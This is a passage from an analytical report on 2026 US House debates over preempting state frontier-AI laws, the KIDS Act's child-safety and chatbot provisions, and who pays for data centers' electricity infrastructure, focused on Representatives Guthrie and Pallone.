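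The rules apply mainly to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that these companies would have to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, which the draft defines as foreseeable risks of more than 50 deaths or injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage. They would have to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the danger was imminent. Independent auditors, licensed by a center in the Commerce Department, would check their compliance. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day.

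In exchange, the draft would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. It would not affect state laws on the use or deployment of AI, generally applicable laws, or common-law remedies such as negligence suits, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, and that state attorneys general could enforce the new federal standards.

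Bullock thinks the preemption clause would reach much further than those three laws. The draft defines development to include training, fine-tuning and testing a model before release. Courts might therefore consider a state law's practical effect as well as its stated subject. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain pork because the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which only federal law could do. By the same logic, a state rule on selling or operating an AI system might count as a rule on development if companies could obey it only by retraining the model. Bullock concludes that the draft contains the best federal framework for frontier safety so far but would do more harm than good without narrower preemption.

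Guthrie was cautiously favorable. On July 1 he said Congress needed to produce a framework before the end of the year and that a recent bipartisan House proposal could be a good starting point (Whitford, *US Rep. Guthrie says 'don't count out' AI regulatory framework this year*, 2026). He almost certainly meant this draft, but calling it a starting point did not commit him to its audits or its three-year limit. Majority Leader Steve Scalise had already said he would look to Guthrie rather than Obernolte for AI legislation (Roll Call, *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress*, 2026).

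Pallone does not appear to have taken a public position of his own on the draft. The closest is a statement from the Democratic House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy, *House AI Commission on AI Discussion Draft* (2026), which said the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment". Pallone is an ex officio co-chair of the commission, according to the Office of Rep. Zoe Lofgren's *Leader Jeffries Announces New House Democratic Commission on AI* (2025). But the statement does not establish his own view, because it went out under the names of the three regular co-chairs, and one of them, Ted Lieu, said the commission spoke only for itself.

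### What each proposal would do to two state laws

The proposals would affect California's frontier law and an Illinois law differently. California's law regulates the companies that build models, while the Illinois law forbids employers to use AI in hiring in ways that discriminate and requires them to disclose that they use it.

| Proposal | California's frontier law | Illinois's law on AI in hiring | New federal rules |
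|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, May 2025 | Blocked for ten years | Probably blocked for ten years | None |
| White House framework, March 2026 | Probably displaced, depending on the bill | At risk, depending on the bill | Left for Congress to write |
| Obernolte–Trahan draft, June 2026 | Displaced for three years | Probably survives | Safety frameworks, incident reports and audits for large frontier developers; no new rules for hiring |

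Under the moratorium, Illinois could still have enforced its general ban on job discrimination, which covers decisions by both people and machines. An applicant could have sued over a biased result but would have lost the right to know that the employer had used AI, and such a case is hard to bring without that knowledge.

The June draft would probably spare the Illinois law because that law regulates how employers use AI. An employer might argue that only retraining the model could remove a tool's bias, which would make the law a rule on development. That argument looks weak, since the employer could stop using the tool. The draft is more likely to override rules on the companies that make such tools. Bullock expects it to displace a Colorado law and some California regulations on automated decisions, and the draft offers no federal equivalent.

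The exchange would be much better for California in the case of its frontier law. Federal duties would replace similar state duties, and federal auditors would add oversight that California does not require. California would mainly lose the freedom to strengthen its law before the three years ended.

### Whether Pallone has been consistent

Pallone supported preemption in the 2022 privacy bill, so he cannot object to it in principle. That bill's preemption had no expiry date, and in that respect it was more drastic than the June 2026 draft's.

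Pallone's record on overriding state laws is consistent if he judges each proposal by what people get in return. The 2022 bill offered substantial federal protections, while the 2025 moratorium offered none. His objections to Guthrie's 2026 privacy bill also fit this standard.

Pallone would have more trouble if he adopted Carson's argument that states must stay free to respond to fast-moving technology, because the 2022 bill would have limited that freedom too. He could answer that AI is changing faster than data collection did, or that its risks are harder to foresee. Either answer would support a short time limit, which the June draft has.

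The draft is a harder test of his position than the moratorium was, because it offers real federal protections against catastrophic risks but almost nothing on privacy or discrimination, his main concerns.

### Where preemption stands

No general federal preemption of state AI laws had passed by early December 2026. In July, members introduced the FRONTIER Act, a narrower bill that takes its provisions on audits and transparency reports for frontier developers from the June draft, according to Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The bill will lapse in January with all other unfinished bills. Guthrie has a few weeks left to meet his own deadline for a framework.

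The arguments have changed little. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that on December 2 a Utah legislator, a technology industry representative and a privacy advocate were still debating whether Congress should override state AI laws. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects different state laws to persist after the midterms but thinks the new Congress could produce a federal standard.

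A moratorium with no federal rules has little chance in a committee that Pallone chairs. A federal standard that replaces some state laws is still possible, because Pallone has accepted that bargain before and Republicans want preemption enough to make concessions for it. Lieu's commission has promised House Democrats a framework by the end of 2026. If that framework allows any preemption, Pallone will have to decide which state laws he would give up and what he would demand in return.

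## Federal rules for children's safety and data centers

Brett Guthrie and Frank Pallone both accept federal rules in two areas where AI directly affects households, children's online safety and electricity bills, but they disagree about how strict the rules should be. In June 2026 they negotiated a child-safety bill that covers AI chatbots. In July their committee unanimously approved a bill on who should pay for the electrical equipment that serves data centers. They disagree more about data centers, where Pallone has threatened to stop new construction.

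### From data collection to child safety

Cathy McMorris Rodgers argued for a general privacy law partly on the grounds of children's safety. While promoting the American Privacy Rights Act in 2024, she said that "data collection is foundationally how these algorithms are developed" and then used to target children, according to Blaze Media's *Top lawmaker addresses 'fear' of kids' data online*. She linked the targeting to eating disorders, self-harm and deaths from pills tainted with fentanyl.

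Her explanation fits social media well. Platforms record what teenagers watch, predict what will hold their attention and show them more of it, so limits on data would weaken the targeting. The explanation fits chatbots less well, because a chatbot can give teenagers dangerous advice using only what they have typed in that conversation.

On September 18, 2024, McMorris Rodgers's committee also approved two bills specifically for children by voice vote, which leaves no record of how each member voted. The Kids Online Safety Act would have made platforms protect minors from certain harms, and COPPA 2.0 would have extended a 1998 children's privacy law to teenagers. Pallone objected that COPPA 2.0 would let parents monitor their teenagers' activity online. The Senate had already passed its own Kids Online Safety Act 91–3, according to Politico's *Kids safety package wins House approval*, but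 House leaders never scheduled a vote on either of the committee's bills.

### The Take It Down Act

The Take It Down Act was the first major online safety law to come through the committee under Guthrie. It protects adults as well as children by making it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent. It covers realistic images made with AI, so a student who turns a classmate's photograph into a fake nude and posts it can face prosecution. Platforms must remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person it depicts, and the FTC enforces this requirement. The law has no rules specific to chatbots and no clause preempting state laws.

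The committee approved the bill 49–1 on April 8, 2025. The House passed it 409–2 later that month, with two Republicans opposed, and President Trump signed it on May 19. Digital rights groups had warned that people could use false requests to remove lawful material, since 48 hours gives a platform little time to check. The law applies only after someone posts an image or threatens to publish one, and it does not require AI developers to prevent their tools from making such images.

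### The chatbot hearing and the first KIDS Act

On November 18, 2025, the oversight subcommittee held a hearing on AI chatbots. Two psychiatrists, Marlynn Wei and John Torous, testified about people who turn to chatbots for emotional support. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, discussed what companies do with the conversations. Pallone argued that Congress should not stop states from regulating AI's harms when it had passed no similar law.

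The commerce subcommittee sent 18 online safety bills to the full committee the next month. Guthrie merged 12 measures into the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act, which he put before the full committee on March 5, 2026, in the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7757* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

Negotiations with Democrats had broken down by then, and the committee approved the package 28–24 with every Democrat opposed, according to Axios' *House GOP advances kids' online safety package*. Democrats objected mainly to the bill's limits on states' power to pass stronger laws and to its lack of a "duty of care", a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against harms that a product's design causes. Guthrie postponed a vote on the separate children's privacy bill, saying talks with Democrats were making progress.

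### The June compromise

Guthrie and Pallone announced a deal on the KIDS Act on June 22. Roll Call's *Bipartisan changes expected to kids' internet safety bill* (2026) reported that the deal would add privacy protections for children, create a registry of data brokers, and make federal rules a minimum for the states. The House passed the revised bill 267–117 on June 29.

Pallone's support probably decided the outcome. Under suspension of the rules, the bill needed two-thirds of the votes cast, or 256 of 384, and it got only 11 more than that.

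Guthrie conceded the most on state laws. The text in the Congressional Record (2026) overrides a state law only where it conflicts with the federal one, and it expressly allows states to give minors greater protection. Pallone called the bill "a floor, not a ceiling" and said states could still impose a duty of care. But he accepted a federal bill that doesn't include one and that disclaims any such duty for social media platforms.

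The bill instead requires platforms to have "reasonable policies, practices, and procedures" to address four kinds of harm: severe threats of violence, sexual exploitation, drugs and other products such as alcohol and gambling, and financial harm from deceptive practices. Platforms must set minors' accounts to the most protective options by default, give parents supervision tools and pay for a yearly independent audit. Pornography sites must verify users' ages, and online game companies must let parents limit whom their children talk to.

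The privacy rules would ban targeted advertising to anyone under 18. Companies would need a parent's consent to collect data from a child under 14. Older teenagers would give their own consent and could see or delete their data themselves, which partly addresses Pallone's 2024 objection about parents monitoring teenagers.

### A companion chatbot and a 15-year-old

A companion chatbot simulates a friend, partner or confidant. Suppose a 15-year-old girl uses one every evening. She lied about her age when she signed up, but she often writes about her tenth-grade homework.

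The KIDS Act's chatbot rules apply if the company knows, or should have known, that a user is under 17. The Congressional Research Service's *The House Passes the KIDS Act* (2026) predicts that courts will ask what a reasonably diligent company would have learned. The homework messages could therefore matter more than the false age, in which case the rules would apply.

| Event | What the KIDS Act would require of the company |
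|---|---|
| She starts her first conversation | A notice that the chatbot is an AI system, repeated only if she asks |
| The chatbot claims to be a licensed therapist | The bill forbids this |
| She writes about suicide | Information on how to reach a crisis hotline |
| She chats for two hours, has dinner and chats for two more | Nothing; advice to take a break is due only after three uninterrupted hours |
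| The chatbot draws her into sexual role-play | Uncertain; the company needs a policy on sexual exploitation, which the bill defines by reference to federal crimes |
| The chatbot encourages her to skip meals or avoid her friends | No specific duty |

The bill would help most in an obvious emergency and much less with gradual emotional dependence, a central worry about companion chatbots. A company could follow every chatbot rule in the bill and still design its product to keep a young user talking.

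Her parents would also get less help than the bill's supporters suggested. Pallone told the House that the bill mandates "safeguards, parental tools, and policies" for services from social media to chatbots, but the chatbot section contains no parental tools. The social media tools apply to services that exist mainly for sharing users' content and that let users find and follow one another, so they usually wouldn't cover a companion app on which each person talks privately to a machine.

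The privacy rules would cover her conversations if the company linked them to her account. The company could not use them for targeted advertising. It could probably use them to train its models if she agreed, and at 15 she could agree without her parents.

The FTC or a state attorney general could sue the company for breaking these rules. The bill has no private right of action, so her parents could not sue under it, but they could still bring a product liability case under state law. Pallone said he intended existing lawsuits against chatbot providers to continue.

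The change on preemption matters a great deal in her case because the June text would leave California's companion chatbot law in force. That law, which took effect in January 2026, requires companies to regularly remind minors that they are talking to AI, and it lets injured users sue. The March version might have replaced it with weaker protection.

### Objections from both directions

Supporters of the Senate's Kids Online Safety Act think the House bill is too weak. The Senate bill would require platforms to use reasonable care in designing features to prevent harms including eating disorders, depression and anxiety. It would apply directly if a platform kept recommending extreme dieting videos to a girl with an eating disorder. The House bill would let her turn off personalized recommendations, but eating disorders are not among the four harms it covers.

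Mary Graw Leary, a law professor at Catholic University, argued that the House bill would also shield social media companies in court, according to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026). The final text preserves state liability law, which weakens that objection. But a company could still tell a jury that it had met the federal standard, and this might persuade some jurors that it had acted reasonably.

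Civil liberties groups think the bill goes too far. In *The House Passed The KIDS Act*, McKinney (2026) of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, described it as an attempt to control Americans' web browsing and private messaging. Her colleague Joe Mullin predicted that platforms would start checking ages to avoid liability, even though the bill does not require most of them to do so. This is plausible because a company that can be liable for what it "should have known" has a reason to find out users' ages. Asking for a driver's license or a face scan affects adults too. A looser standard would reduce the pressure to check ages, but it would also let the company in the example above ignore the homework messages.

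### What the Senate may change

The Senate Commerce Committee unanimously approved its own Kids Online Safety Act on August 5, 2026 (Hagen, 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*). It advanced three other bills the same day, and the four together covered addictive design features and AI chatbots, according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. Several senators had called the House package "toothless". The committee vote is the latest reported step toward a final law. The KIDS Act will lapse in January 2027 unless the Senate acts first.

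State AI laws could complicate a deal. Politico reported that Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who sponsors the Senate bill, was working with the White House on a separate package that could block some of those laws. The Guthrie–Pallone compromise contains no such provision, but the business news site PYMNTS reported that negotiators expected to revisit the issue in the Senate. Pallone might then have to choose between stronger federal protection for children and the state authority he won in June.

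The House committee has meanwhile continued with narrower bills. According to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, its commerce subcommittee approved the RESET Act by voice vote later in 2026. The bill aims to reduce teenagers' exposure to social media.

### How a data center can raise other people's bills

A large data center may need new power lines and substations. The local utility builds them and, with regulators' approval, recovers the cost from its customers over many years. Other customers' bills can rise if the data center pays less than the full cost of the equipment built for it.

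In this example with invented numbers, a utility with 500,000 household customers builds equipment for one data center at a cost of $60 million a year. Under the utility's usual formula, the data center pays 40 percent, or $24 million. The households share the other $36 million, which adds $72 a year, or $6 a month, to each bill. If the data center closes early and pays nothing, the increase becomes $10 a month.

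A data center can raise electricity bills, but it also helps pay for the existing grid, which can offset some or all of the increase. The effect on bills depends largely on the rates that state regulators set.

Data centers can also raise the price of electricity itself when demand grows faster than supply. PJM, the grid operator for New Jersey and all or part of 12 other states, pays power plants to be available when demand peaks. The price of these payments for most of its region rose from about $29 per megawatt-day for 2024–25 to about $270 for 2025–26, and PJM's independent market monitor blamed data centers for much of the cost. A data center could raise this price for other customers even if it paid for all the power lines built to serve it.

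### The Ratepayer Protection Act

Guthrie, who wants far more electricity for AI, has backed the Ratepayer Protection Act, a modest answer to the first of these problems. The bill would require states to consider a federal standard under which data centers pay the full cost of the electricity infrastructure needed to serve them. Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, and Kathy Castor, a Florida Democrat, sponsored it. A subcommittee approved it in June (PYMNTS, *House Panel Advances Ratepayer Protection Bill Amid Calls for Stronger Action*, 2026), and the full committee approved it unanimously in July.

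The word "consider" means that a state would have to examine the standard but could reject it. Congress has used this method before in electricity law, which leaves most decisions about retail rates to the states. In the example above, the $6 monthly charge would be removed only if the state adopted the standard. Higher prices for the electricity itself would probably remain either way.

The unanimous vote therefore shows that members agreed on a principle more than on a strong rule. *Pallone plots data center crackdown* (Siegel, 2026) reports that Democrats called the bill a good first step, while Republicans hoped it would show voters that the party had noticed the backlash against data centers. The committee's approval is the last reported step for the bill.

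### Pallone's data center moratorium

Pallone went much further on June 24, at the subcommittee session on the Ratepayer Protection Act. "Congress should take this political groundswell seriously with a data center moratorium," he said (Siegel, 2026, *Pallone calls for national data center moratorium*). He wanted the moratorium to last until the country had found a way to protect its air, water and power bills, according to a statement quoted in *Representative Pallone*, a petition from Food & Water Watch, an environmental group that supports the idea.

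By late July he had reversed the order, telling Siegel that he would first seek "federal guardrails", made up of pollution rules, siting standards and protections for electricity customers. If Congress could not achieve those, he said, the possibility of a data center moratorium was "certainly real".

New York had just paused new data center permits while officials worked on rules, and Pallone said that approach and his own were "kind of both saying the same thing". But New York's pause stops projects that are ready to build, while Pallone's July plan would let construction continue unless the effort to write rules failed.

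His reasons were partly local, as about half a dozen towns in his central New Jersey district had recently imposed their own moratoriums or rejected major projects. Over four months, his staff had met with Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, Meta, Oracle, Amazon and SpaceXAI to ask about their projects' energy use, environmental effects and commitments to nearby communities. Those meetings suggest he was preparing detailed rules as well as making a threat.

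The threat of a data center moratorium was weak in the summer because few in Congress supported it. Siegel and Portuondo (2026), in *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill*, reported on July 1 that the committee was not considering one. Castor, a senior Democrat on the committee, said she understood Pallone's position but added, "I don't think you can say, 'We're going to just stop everything now.'" Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, said he had not taken that position himself. Chuck Schumer, the party's Senate leader, said Democrats wanted data centers to pay their fair share but had not opposed building them.

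A national halt would also conflict somewhat with Pallone's defense of state authority in the KIDS Act, because it would bind states that want data centers as well as those that do not. He could reply that pollution and electricity prices cross state lines. That is a reasonable argument for national rules, but a weaker one for stopping projects that would meet those rules.

Support for a national data center moratorium has grown since the election. On November 17 a group of leading and newly elected House Democrats called for one, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). Their call makes Pallone's threat more credible, but it does not show that he has returned to his June position, and his July interview remains the fullest public account of his plan. Guthrie was still firmly opposed to a pause on November 18, according to Patteson and Merino's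 *Daily on Energy* (2026). Even if Pallone won over his own party, President Trump could veto a moratorium. He could also veto stronger rules on who pays for the grid, but those rules could build on a principle that every voting Republican on the committee has already endorsed.
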